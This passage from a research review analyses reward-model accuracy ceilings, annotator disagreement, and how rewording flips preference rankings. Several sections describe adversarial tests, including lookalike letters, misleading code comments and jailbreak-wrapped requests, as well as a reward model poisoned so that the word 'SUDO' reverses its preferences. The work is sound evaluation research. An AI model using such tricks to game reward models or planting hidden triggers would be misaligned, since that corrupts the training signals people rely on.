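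Their results are detailed enough to correct this. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. In a 3–2 split, the other four designers are tied 2–2 if the designer being predicted is in the majority, and favor the other image 3–1 if that designer is in the minority. If a tie counts as half, designers predict one another correctly 30% of the time on these pairs, not 60%, and the overall ceiling falls to 0.60. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), a study of how people compare faces, reports both versions of the ceiling. It uses the version that includes the person's own judgments as an upper bound and the version that excludes them as a lower bound.

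Zhu and colleagues give a second ceiling, 0.767, which assumes that a model gets every unanimous and 4–1 pair right and half of the 3–2 pairs. If the annotators had chosen their labels by tossing coins, the same formula would give a ceiling of 0.69, although no model could predict those labels more than half the time.

The best model trained on the designers' choices scored 0.611. That is far below 0.741 but about level with 0.60, so whether the model looks poor or as good as a typical designer depends on the choice of formula. The unanimous pairs are more informative, and the model scored only 0.653 on them. Some of this unanimity could be luck, but designers choosing at random would be unanimous on only about 6% of all pairs. Even if that many pairs were unanimous by chance, a model that got the other unanimous pairs right would score about 0.82, so disagreement among the designers can't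 account for the shortfall.

They also looked for signs of rival camps among the designers by measuring how often the majority preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern known as a cycle. Cycles were no more common than expected by chance on any criterion, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers had a weak shared preference obscured by individual noise. That would put the designers nearer to the first population in the table. But rival camps don't always produce cycles. If three designers rank the images one way and two rank them in reverse, the majority always agrees with the three, so no cycle appears.

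In speech synthesis, disagreement among listeners probably explains most of the problem. Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, compared automatic quality scores with listeners' preferences. For recordings from four commercial systems, they collected 15 votes per pair. When they split the listeners into random halves, the two majorities agreed only 53% of the time, compared with 81% for a set of recordings with audible flaws. The best automatic score was 53% accurate on the commercial recordings and 91% accurate on the flawed ones. The automatic scores still worked to some extent on commercial recordings, since they almost always ranked a clean one above a copy with added noise.

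By the earlier reasoning, 53% agreement between halves implies a ceiling of between 53% and 62% for predicting a half's majority. Asonitis and colleagues use 76% as their main human ceiling, which makes the automatic scores look much worse. That figure is the share of listeners who agreed with a majority that included their own vote, and it covers only pairs with a clear majority.

Having few labels per pair also inflates the estimated ceiling. If people are evenly divided on a pair, three annotators will split 3–0 a quarter of the time and 2–1 otherwise. The average majority is then 75%, although the true figure is 50%. Inoshita estimated how much of a classifier's error was unavoidable in a dataset with about 3.4 annotators per item. The estimates ranged from 38% to 103% depending on the method, and a figure above 100% would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible model. Inoshita's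 strictest checks supported only the claim that at least about 33% of the error was unavoidable. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have three to five annotators per pair, so they are open to the same problem.

### Correcting a model's score for noise

Researchers can also adjust the model's accuracy upwards to allow for mistakes in the labels. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) does this for an automatic scorer of travel itineraries. Three travel experts judged each of 1,468 pairs of itineraries, choosing one or neither, and any two experts agreed 71.7% of the time. Qu and colleagues extend the calculation of q to three possible answers and estimate that a typical expert matches the truth 83.9% of the time. The scorer agreed with the experts' labels on 60.3% of pairs. After allowing for the experts' mistakes, Qu and colleagues conclude that the scorer matches the truth 68.9% of the time,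 or 82.1% as often as an expert does.

However, the adjustment treats each label as a single expert's choice, when the labels were in fact majority votes. Under Qu and colleagues' assumptions, a majority of three is right about 96% of the time, so the labels contain much less noise to correct. With that figure, the scorer's adjusted accuracy is only about 62%.

Qu and colleagues check their assumptions by predicting how often all three experts would agree. They predicted 59.4%, and the actual figure was 59.0%. This is weak support, because with only two options the rate of three-way agreement would follow from the rate of pairwise agreement, whatever caused the disagreement. The prediction could have been wrong only because the experts had a third option, "neither". The check can't show whether the experts made mistakes or had different ideas of a good holiday. If they had different ideas,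 some pairs have no true answer for the scorer to match, and the adjusted accuracy has no clear meaning.

### Reward models on subjective requests

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, argue that disagreement among people also limits how accurate reward models can be. They collected 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where users choose between two chatbots' answers to their own questions, and kept only creative or everyday requests that did not call for technical accuracy. Seven reward models scored from 59.0% to 84.1% on RewardBench 2, a test whose questions mostly have right answers, but only 60.0% to 68.7% on a set of the subjective comparisons held back for testing.

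Part of this narrowing arises because guessing scores differ between the tests. Random guessing scores 25% on RewardBench 2, as *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) notes, but 50% on a choice between two responses. If scores are rescaled so that guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, the models range from 45% to 79% on RewardBench 2 and from 20% to 37% on the two-response test. The drop is still large, and the range is still about half as wide.

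Jia and colleagues attribute the accuracy limit of about 70% to disagreement among users, noting that human agreement on preferences is at most 70% to 80%. But those figures come from other datasets. Each LMArena comparison has only one user's vote, so nobody can calculate agreement from the votes. Even if 70% were the right agreement figure, the highest possible accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 82%. The best model would be close to that maximum only if users were unanimous on some requests and evenly divided on the rest.

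Jia and colleagues' main experiment seems to offer stronger evidence. They showed GPT-4o both responses and asked why someone might prefer each one. They then gave a judge the reasons for preferring the response the user had chosen. As the judge, GPT-4.1 picked that response about 95% of the time, and a small reward model trained to use such reasons picked it about 97% of the time. The same small model trained without the reasons reached only 62% to 65%. They interpret these results to mean that reward models fail because users want different things, and that the models succeed when given that information about the user.

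But GPT-4o, rather than the users, wrote the reasons after reading both responses. A reason such as a preference for concise answers can therefore practically identify the shorter one. When Jia and colleagues supplied the reasons for the response the user had rejected, the trained model picked that response about 97% of the time. It would have done equally well if the users had chosen at random or if everyone had agreed with them. The experiment shows that models can match a description to a response and that someone could make a case for either response, but it doesn't measure how divided the users were. A better test would ask users for their criteria before they saw any responses.

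Jia and colleagues also sorted the reasons into two groups by meaning and found that the groups were unrelated to which responses users had chosen. They infer that people's preferences conflict, since some want detail and others want brevity. They may be right, but the analysis pooled every request. Users might all want detail about a historical event and brevity in a birthday message, without disagreeing with each other.

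Other results show that labels can't explain all of the errors weaker reward models make. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on the same 376 general-purpose comparisons with a clear human winner. One was 74.2% accurate and the other 59.6%. These prompts were not selected for being subjective, so the higher score doesn't disprove a limit of 70% on Jia and colleagues' data. *RMGAP* is another reason to be cautious about attributing errors to labels, since its best model also reached only about 70% accuracy when the prompt itself called for the style of one response.

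The type of request seems to matter. The best model in Jia and colleagues' test, from the Skywork series, scored 68.7% on subjective requests. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that the same model scored 79.6%, about 11 points higher, on a version of PPE Preference, which *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes as 16,000 human-labelled pairs from the same website. Users may disagree more about subjective requests, or the model may be worse at judging creative writing, and single votes can't distinguish the two.

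### How disagreement could cause flips

Disagreement limits accuracy directly, but it can cause flips only indirectly, through the scores that the model learns. A simple illustrative model shows how. Suppose a reward model gives a pair a margin of m, and rewording shifts the margin by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s. The ranking flips if the shift is in the opposite direction to the margin and larger than it:

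flip probability = Φ(−|m| / s)

Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Suppose also that the reward model has learned exactly how people divide, so that the Bradley–Terry formula converts each split into a margin. The chance that one rewording causes a flip is then:

| People's preferences | Margin | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
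| 55:45 | 0.2 | 21% | 34% | 42% |
| 62:38 | 0.5 | 2% | 16% | 31% |
| 73:27 | 1 | under 0.01% | 2% | 16% |
| 88:12 | 2 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 2% |

The split among people determines m, and s depends on how sensitive the reward model is to wording. Disagreement alone never flips the ranking, because if s were 0, even a response with a lead of 0.01 would keep it under every rewording.

The two populations with 65% agreement have very different flip rates because their disagreement is spread differently across pairs. If every annotator is right 77.4% of the time on every pair, a model trained on their individual labels learns a margin of about 1.23 for each pair, and only 0.7% of pairs flip when s is 0.5. If 30% of pairs are unanimous and the rest are evenly divided, the divided pairs have margins of 0 and half of them flip, or 35% of all pairs.

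These flips would barely affect accuracy, so a model could be fragile on divisive questions without any sign of it in its accuracy. When a share p of people prefer one response, a model that switches from it to the other lowers its expected accuracy on that pair by 2p − 1, which is 10 percentage points for a 55:45 split and zero for an even one.

If disagreement causes flips only by making margins small, flips at large margins must have another cause. When s is 0.5, a pair with a margin of 2 should flip about three times in 100,000 rewordings. If 5% of such pairs flipped, disagreement could not be the reason. The reward model might be reacting to an irrelevant feature of the new wording, or the rewording might have changed the question.

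Researchers can estimate s by measuring how far margins move, including on pairs that never flip, and then compare the predicted flips with the actual ones. They need to count flips consistently, because a pair with a 34% chance of flipping under one rewording has an 88% chance of flipping at least once in five, if the shifts are independent. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* uses a stricter test for reward models that judge robots. It counts a case only if one wording of the goal produces a failure-level score and another produces a success-level score, so small shifts around a single cut-off don't count.

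The formula simplifies in several ways. Shifts may not follow a normal distribution, and a few rewordings could have very large effects. Some pairs may be more sensitive to rewording than others. The original wording is one of many possible wordings, so its margin contains some noise, and a pair with a large measured margin may really be close. Reward models also score on different scales, so only the ratio of m to s is comparable between them. The biggest assumption is that margins reflect how people divide. Zhang and colleagues found large margins on divisive pairs, which contradicts this assumption and would make flips less likely than the table suggests.

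Small margins can also arise without any disagreement. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examined two language models that repeatedly judged pairs of responses. When the models scored each response separately, the average gap within a pair was 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other. When they had to choose a winner, their choice often changed on questions where the scores were nearly equal. This fits the formula, but it doesn't show that people would have disagreed about those responses. Everyone might have found them equally good. A reward model that can't distinguish a correct proof from a flawed one would also give the two similar scores, and it would flip just as often as a model that had accurately learned an even split.

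## Experiments that leave the labels alone

If a result changes while the labels stay the same, disagreement among annotators cannot be the whole explanation. Researchers have applied this reasoning in experiments that reword the test pairs, build reward models on different language models, or test different architectures against one set of labels. The labels may still be noisy or divided, but they are equally so on both sides of each comparison. Disagreement can still contribute by making the margins between scores small, and these experiments rarely show how close a ranking was before the change.

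### Twenty-eight transformations

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench by altering the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways, each meant to preserve the meaning or at least the correct ranking. Some transformations use fixed templates, such as surrounding the text with quotation marks or appending a made-up Twitter handle. Others imitate the noise of ordinary use, for example by having a language model paraphrase the prompt and both responses, or by translating them into Spanish and back five times. The rest target particular subjects. For code, one transformation adds the comment "# bad" after each line of the better program and "# good" after each line of the worse one. For safety, Wu and colleagues wrap a dangerous request in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to keep a chatbot from refusing.

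The experiments compare rankings because some transformations could reasonably lower a score. An answer inside ten quotation marks looks odd, but if both answers have them, the better one should still rank higher. The experiments measure the drop in accuracy, averaged over all the pairs to which a transformation applies.

The tests covered ten leading reward models, seven that give a single score and three generative ones. Adding quotation marks or Twitter handles changed accuracy by two percentage points or less in most models. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more, from 91% to 75% in an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and from 88% to 80% in a 20-billion-parameter InternLM model. Misleading code comments reduced one model's accuracy from 96% to 10%. The single-score model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

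Wu and colleagues found the clearest defect by replacing ordinary letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "е". Readers would see no difference, so their preferences could not change. Yet one model's accuracy fell from 90% to 51%, and that of both 70-billion-parameter generative models fell to 59%. Few users type in mixed alphabets, but the result shows that accuracy can drop sharply without any change of meaning or dispute about values.

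Models also react very differently to the same altered pairs. With one jailbreak that asks the chatbot to play an amoral character, accuracy on safety pairs rose from 91% to 96% for a generative Skywork model and fell from 91% to 8% for a generative model from Meta. The labels were the same for both models, so they can't account for the difference.

Flipped rankings can even raise accuracy. When Wu and colleagues appended meaningless phrases such as "and true is true", one model's accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, so at least 12% of its rankings must have flipped.

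### Drops by subject

Wu and colleagues give a breakdown by subject for a reward model they trained on HelpSteer2. The last column of this table is an estimate based on their figures.

| Category | Original accuracy | Drop, all transformations | Drop, paraphrase only | Estimated flips under paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 15.3 points | 5.0 points | 6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 16.6 points | 6.6 points | 16% |
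| Safety | 84.6% | 9.2 points | 11.8 points | 17% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 20.7 points | 4.9 points | 7% |

Reasoning loses the most accuracy on average across all transformations and Safety the least, but under paraphrase Safety loses the most and Reasoning the least. Much of this reversal comes from the choice of transformations. Reasoning consists of code and mathematics, so its average includes the misleading comments and swapped answer formats, which lower accuracy a lot and don't apply to Safety. Paraphrase allows a fairer comparison, at least between Safety and the two chat categories. The paraphrase figure for Reasoning is harder to interpret, because Wu and colleagues state in their list of transformations that they did not paraphrase mathematics or code.

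Safety loses more than twice as much accuracy as Chat under paraphrase, but Safety and Chat Hard have similar estimated flip rates, which weakens the case that value-laden items are more fragile when only the wording changes. The estimates assume that paraphrase flips a share f of rankings, whether or not they were right. If the original accuracy is a, accuracy loses a × f from correct rankings that flip and gains (1 − a) × f from wrong ones, so it drops by f × (2a − 1). Solving for f gives 17% for Safety and 16% for Chat Hard. Accuracy drops less on Chat Hard because the model had ranked many of those pairs wrongly, and some flips corrected them. If wrong rankings flip more easily than right ones, the true flip rates are higher.

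The paired responses in Chat Hard differ subtly, mostly in ways that have nothing to do with morals. The flip rate on Chat Hard suggests that paraphrase has the greatest effect on pairs that are hard for the model to distinguish, whatever their subject.

Safety is only a rough stand-in for value-laden prompts. It mainly tests whether a reward model ranks a refusal higher when a request is dangerous or offensive. In one example, the user asks for their roofer's passport number and the better response declines, a label few people would dispute. Questions about politics, family duties or how to discipline a pet divide people far more, and they could just as easily appear in a chat category. Each RewardBench pair also has only one labeled winner, so the results don't show whether paraphrase did more damage where people disagreed. The model's training may matter too, since HelpSteer2 has no explicit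 safety examples and a model can be unreliable on a subject simply because it has seen little of it.

### Training for consistency without new labels

Wu and colleagues then trained a more robust model on the same human ratings. They had a language model paraphrase every response in HelpSteer2 and added a penalty for scoring the two versions differently. In simplified form, the loss for each response is:

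loss = (score − human rating)² + α × (score − score of paraphrase)²

They set α to 10. A score that is 0.5 away from the human rating adds 0.25 to the loss, while a paraphrase that moves the score by 0.5 adds 2.5. For comparison, they trained another model with the paraphrases added as extra examples, each with the original rating.

| Category | Drop, standard training | Drop, extra examples | Drop, consistency penalty | Accuracy after transformation, standard | Accuracy after transformation, penalty |
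|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15.3 | 12.2 | 7.9 | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 16.6 | 12.9 | 8.7 | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 9.2 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 20.7 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the drops in every category, even though most of the transformations look nothing like a paraphrase. Since the human ratings hadn't changed, the standard model's extra fragility was avoidable. A model could lower the penalty by shrinking all its scores, but its margins would shrink too, and its preferences would flip just as often. The smaller drops therefore suggest that rewording moved the scores less relative to the margins.

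The penalty cut the drop on Safety under paraphrase alone from 11.8 points to 3.9. It added no information about people's preferences, so it should not have helped this much if divided labels had left the model with margins too small to survive any rewording. On Chat Hard, however, the drop barely changed, from 6.6 points to 6.4, so the penalty didn't solve the problem for every kind of difficult pair.

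The penalty also lowered accuracy on the original pairs in every category. On Safety, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.9%, enough that the standard model remained more accurate on the transformed pairs too. Wu and colleagues suggest that the lack of safety examples in the training data explains this. The data also lack explicit code and mathematics, yet the penalty improved accuracy on transformed Reasoning pairs.

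The more robust model was also useful for choosing responses. Wu and colleagues had a language model write 64 responses to each prompt and used each reward model to pick one. An automatic judge preferred the robust model's choices to the standard model's in up to 59% of cases. The judge was the same Llama model that had written the paraphrases for training, so human judges might have provided a fairer test.

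### Falling confidence

A reward model can become less confident without changing its ranking. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in 26 reward models. They convert each margin into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula and call the result the model's confidence in the better response. If rewording lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.70, the ranking stays the same but is closer to reversing.

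They divide the average fall in confidence by the standard deviation of the changes across pairs to get an effect size. To check whether a fall could be due to chance, they randomly reverse the sign of each pair's change, recalculate the average, and repeat this many times. If few of the recalculated averages are as large as the real one, the fall is statistically significant.

Zang and colleagues made ten kinds of changes, five to the prompt and five to the responses. On chat questions, adding spaces around the punctuation in the prompt significantly lowered confidence in only 3 of the 26 models. Replacing key words in the responses with synonyms significantly lowered it in 20, and translating the responses into another language in 22. They conclude that many reward models rely more on particular words and styles than on meaning. The Gemma-based Skywork models showed no significant drops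 in confidence on chat questions, while several Llama-based models from the same developer showed many.

In Zang and colleagues' charts, confidence held up well in mathematics and code but fell much more in chat and safety, which they describe as subjective. Reasoning suffered most in reWordBench, but Wu and colleagues had attacked code and mathematics with tricks designed for those subjects, while Zang and colleagues made the same ten kinds of changes in every subject. When the changes are ordinary, both studies find more trouble in safety than in technical subjects.

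The pattern fits the label-disagreement explanation, but confidence can also be stable because the model is ignorant. A reward model that can't distinguish a valid proof from a flawed one will have a confidence of about 0.5 before and after rewording, and will count as robust under this method. Confidence may have started lower in some subjects than in others, leaving less room for it to fall. Zang and colleagues also did not measure how much people disagreed about individual pairs, so their results can't show whether the pattern comes from disagreement or from other differences between chat and mathematics.

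Falling confidence may still have practical consequences. Zang and colleagues used ten of the reward models to train chatbots, once with ordinary data and once with altered prompts and responses. The chatbots trained on altered data did worse when the reward model had shown larger falls in confidence, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The correlation with changes in accuracy was only −0.26 and not significant. But the researchers chose five reward models with large falls in confidence and five with small ones, which tends to produce a stronger correlation than random selection.

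### Searching for a rewording that works

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses a more aggressive test, which searches for a paraphrase that flips the model's ranking. The test first calculates which five tokens in each response most influence the score. GPT-4o then rewrites the text at those points, with instructions to keep the meaning. The process repeats until the ranking flips or 15 rounds have passed.

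The resulting figures measure how often the search succeeded, so they are much higher than the chance of a flip under one ordinary paraphrase. If the 15 attempts were independent, a 3.5% chance of a flip on each would flip 41% of pairs.

The researchers tested four models on pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people and models into repeating popular misconceptions:

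| Reward model | Harmlessness: initially correct | Harmlessness: flipped | TruthfulQA: initially correct | TruthfulQA: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama-based | 61.9% | 41.0% | 28.4% | 63.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen-based | 63.8% | 37.8% | 28.4% | 64.1% |
| Beaver | 53.0% | 53.2% | 14.4% | 60.0% |
| Deliberately poisoned model | 73.9% | 30.7% | 63.6% | 27.7% |

Three of the four models flipped more often on factual questions than on harmlessness. If disagreement over values were the main cause of flips, we would expect the opposite. But the search covered only pairs that the model initially ranked correctly, which for those three models were between 14% and 28% of the TruthfulQA pairs. When a model usually prefers the wrong answer, it may only barely prefer the right answer in the few pairs it gets right, so those pairs would be easy to flip. Consistent with this, the table shows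 the lowest flip rates where initial accuracy is highest, and the poisoned model, which did reasonably well on both sets, flipped at similar rates on both.

The factual labels also have problems. The researchers had language models answer the TruthfulQA questions, used software to score each answer's similarity to reference answers, and labelled an answer as the worse one if it scored below 0.5. A true answer in unusual words could therefore be mislabelled. Some of the reward models' apparent errors may be labelling errors, and restricting the test to pairs the models initially ranked correctly would not remove every mislabelled pair.

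The researchers also tried to repair the flips without changing the reward model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then used reworded pairs with their original labels to train a small correction to the score. The correction restored the original ranking for 52% to 82% of paraphrase flips on TruthfulQA, but only 21% to 65% on harmlessness. The models often contained enough information to recover the labelled ranking, though less often on harmlessness, which is closer to values.

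The researchers attribute the flips to unstable features that react to irrelevant wording. Their evidence for paraphrases is mixed. A detector based on the features classified 95% of cases correctly for the Llama-based Skywork model, but only 73% when Claude rather than GPT-4o had written the paraphrases, so it had partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. In another experiment on the poisoned model, suppressing the supposedly unstable features restored 35.4% of the flipped rankings, barely more than the 34.8% restored by suppressing randomly chosen features.

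The poisoned model shows that bad labels can cause flips without any disagreement. Its makers corrupted 10% of its training examples so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt would reverse its preferences. Adding the word flipped 92.5% of the harmlessness pairs that the model had initially ranked correctly. Keeping the labels fixed during a test therefore doesn't rule out faults that a model learned from its training labels.

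### Different base models, same preference data

Reward models can also differ because developers build them on different language models. In their 2025 study of one-word answers, Christian and colleagues compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. As the greatest thing ever, the model based on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, and the one based on Llama scored "freedom" highest.

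Christian and colleagues also compared the ten models in that study with human rankings from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and ideas. They used Kendall's tau, a measure of how similarly two lists are ordered, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.55 between reward models and 0.29 between the models and the website's users. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and another ranked "Sports bra" first. The users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not, so we can't treat every difference from their ranking as a mistake.

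Some differences between users' and models' rankings are hard to defend as a matter of taste. Users ranked "Black people" about 200th out of more than 7,000 items, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that the names of minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected responses in training data. If so, the models would have learned to penalise a group's name even if every annotator agreed, correctly, that the racist responses containing it should be rejected.

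The 2025 study could not fully isolate the effect of the base model, because most of the reward models differed in several ways at once. Christian and colleagues avoided that problem in their 2026 comparison by using identical data and settings. They ran it on two preference datasets with no examples in common, one of them a Skywork collection of about 77,000 pairs, and described the difference in values as "surprisingly durable". Llama and Gemma still differ in size, vocabulary and the text their developers trained them on, so the experiment doesn't identify which of these matters.

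The difference also affects the answers a chatbot is most likely to learn. Among the ten highest-scoring answers to positive prompts, the existing Gemma-based reward models averaged 5 words about relationships and none about individual achievement or freedom, while the Llama-based ones averaged 3.67 and 2.33. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, the preferences reversed, as they should if the models differ in what they value and not just in which words they favour. The preferences for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity did not reverse, so the evidence that the models differ in those values is weaker.

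To trace the difference to the language models themselves, Christian and colleagues treated the gap between their word probabilities as a reward. Reinforcement learning raises a word's probability when its reward is high, so we can work backwards and ask which rewards would turn Gemma into Llama. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it probability q, the basic answer is log q − log p. This exaggerates differences between words that neither model would ever use, so they weight it by the average probability:

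score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

If p is 0.1 and q is 0.4, the unweighted difference is 1.39 and the score is 0.35. If a meaningless fragment has probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million, the unweighted difference is 6.9, but the score is almost zero. Among more than 85,000 shared words and fragments, "Freedom" scored highest on the "greatest thing" prompt and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models that the researchers compared, and the gap generally grew with model size.

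These results show that a reward model's values depend partly on its base model, but not that one base model makes its preferences flip more often than another. A reward model could prefer "freedom" to "love" under every wording and still have low accuracy on a value-laden test if the annotators preferred "love".

### One success on subjective writing

WritingPreferenceBench, a 2025 benchmark of creative writing, compares reward models with different architectures on the same labels. It includes only pairs for which annotators agreed on the better piece. Single-score reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing. One generative reward model reached 81.8% on the English pairs, but other generative models scored far lower.

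An accuracy ceiling applies to every model, so one high score shows that the ceiling is at least that high. If a share f of the labels were random, even a perfect model could expect to match only 1 − f/2 of all the labels. A score of 81.8% therefore implies that f is at most about 36%. For at least about 64% of the English pairs, something in the text predicts which piece people preferred. The failure of many other models doesn't contradict this, because they may share a weakness.

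The successful model may have relied on a superficial clue that happened to match people's choices, so its score doesn't show that it can recognize good writing. The result also doesn't prove that generative models are better suited to the task, because other generative models did badly, and reward models from different developers differ in training data and base model as well as architecture. A fairer test would train a single-score model and a generative model from the same base model on the same pairs.

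Filtering for agreement removes most contested items, so the benchmark tests whether models can learn tastes that people share, not how well they handle questions that divide people. The filter is imperfect when there are few annotators, because they can agree by chance on a pair that divides people. One careless annotator can also cause it to discard a pair on which people broadly agree. The remaining pairs should on average be easier than unfiltered ones, which makes 52.7% a poor result for the single-score models.

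### When a paraphrase changes the question

Rewording a moral question may change which response is better. "Should I put my mother in a home?" and "Should I arrange residential care for my mother?" describe the same decision, but the first suggests guilt and the second suggests that the person has begun to plan. A response that addresses guilt may be better for the first question but irrelevant to the second.

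Wu and colleagues told the paraphrasing model to keep the meaning "completely" the same, and they judged the results reasonable after small manual checks. If the reward model were as accurate on the new questions as on the old ones, the paraphrases would have to reverse the right answer on about 17% of pairs to explain the whole 11.8-point drop on Safety. That seems too many, because most of the choices in this category are between refusing a dangerous request and complying with it, and a change of tone rarely makes it right to hand over, for example, someone's passport number. A 17% reversal rate would be easier to believe on more delicate questions.

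The model with the consistency penalty lost only 3.9 points on Safety under paraphrase. This small drop is not good evidence that the paraphrases rarely changed the right answer, because a model trained to ignore paraphrasing would also ignore real changes of meaning.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* partly avoids the objection by rewriting only the responses. This keeps the moral question the same but may change the quality of the answers. In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The preferred response originally began by observing that the user seems to turn to alcohol for calm. The paraphrase begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding". The advice is similar, but some readers would find the new version flippant and prefer the other response. The study counts the reversal in the model's preference as an error and doesn't report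 having people check the rewritten pairs.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on paraphrases. Adding a random username to the end of a chat prompt significantly lowered confidence in 12 of the 26 models that Zang and colleagues tested, and a username can't change what someone is asking. Lookalike letters leave the visible text unchanged. The comparison between Llama and Gemma involves no rewording, since both reward models receive the same prompts.

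Replacing one word with a close synonym can also leave a model's scores largely unchanged. When Christian and colleagues changed "greatest thing ever" to "best thing ever", all ten models scored the possible answers much as before. Asking for the worst thing ever did not simply reverse the ranking. Answers such as "depends" scored well for both questions, and the negative question made scores more sensitive to differences between negative words.

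People show a similar effect. Christian and colleagues cite research in which participants chose between an exciting holiday with serious drawbacks and an unremarkable one. Participants tended to pick the exciting holiday both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel. The two questions ought to produce opposite answers, but the first draws attention to advantages and the second to disadvantages. To tell whether a particular flip is an error, researchers would therefore need to know whether people also change their minds with the new wording.

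## Studies of why annotators disagree

Experiments that hold the labels fixed can't show why annotators disagreed. Most public preference datasets can't either, because they have one annotator per pair or contain only a combined label. With help from the creators of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues released the individual labels for both datasets and examined samples of the pairs annotators disagreed on to identify the causes.

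### How the annotators labelled the pairs

In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of responses, and each could call a tie or mark one response as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response separately, so Zhang and colleagues derived preferences by subtracting one rating from the other. They counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

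A pair of responses counts as diverging if annotators disagreed about which one they preferred, unless every preference was slight. For example, a pair with three slight preferences for A and one significant preference for B counts, but a pair with two slight preferences for each doesn't. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge.

These shares don't by themselves show that people wanted different things. If four annotators each independently mislabeled one pair in ten, 34% of pairs would have at least one dissenting label. However, errors at that rate would make any two annotators differ on only 18% of pairs, and MultiPref's annotators differed far more often. Two of the four were crowdworkers and two were subject experts. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, including cases where only one called a tie.

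### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues developed a list of causes of disagreement from 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs in each dataset. The last two columns of this table give the share of diverging pairs with each cause.

| Cause | What divides annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Each response fits a different reading of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
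| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a request is acceptable | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the chatbot should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | One response helps and the other declines | 5% | 4% |
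| Two refusals | How to decline | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one chatbot wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and annotators disagreed about which response was better. The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" is an example of an underspecified task. One chatbot described itself as a database server, while the other printed a command prompt and waited.

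The classification is only moderately reliable. The team's alphas were 0.68, which is above Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions, and 0.62, which is below it. Kappa, which counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 and 0.58.

A more serious problem is that the researchers inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators. Most pairs of responses differ in length, so a researcher can nearly always name verbosity as the cause, even if one annotator misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button. The list has no category for such careless labels. The paper's abstract calls one class "annotation errors", but that class covers mistakes in the responses, which some annotators miss and others notice but consider minor.

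Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, take the results to mean that annotation error accounts for fewer than 25% of the disagreements. The categories don't support that figure, because any of them could include careless labels. One check would be to classify pairs on which annotators agreed. If differences in length were just as common among those pairs, length would be a poor explanation for the disagreements.

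In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators who had labelled toxic comments reviewed their own disagreements. Their answers had originally matched on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside cases where they accepted both answers as equally right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. In most of the remaining disagreements, they recognised that the other answer was based on a valid reading. The exercise shows that errors and compatible answers can look like conflict, though the results may differ for preference pairs.

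### How much of the disagreement concerns values

Three of the ten causes are most closely related to values: safety, the choice between complying and refusing, and the choice between two refusals. Because these can overlap, together they account for between 20% and 41% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, or 8% to 16% of all its pairs. In HelpSteer2 they account for 4% of diverging pairs and 1% of all pairs. Including refusals based on capabilities would raise the upper limits for diverging pairs to 45% in MultiPref and 8% in HelpSteer2. The samples were small, and even with 100 pairs, a share of 20% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

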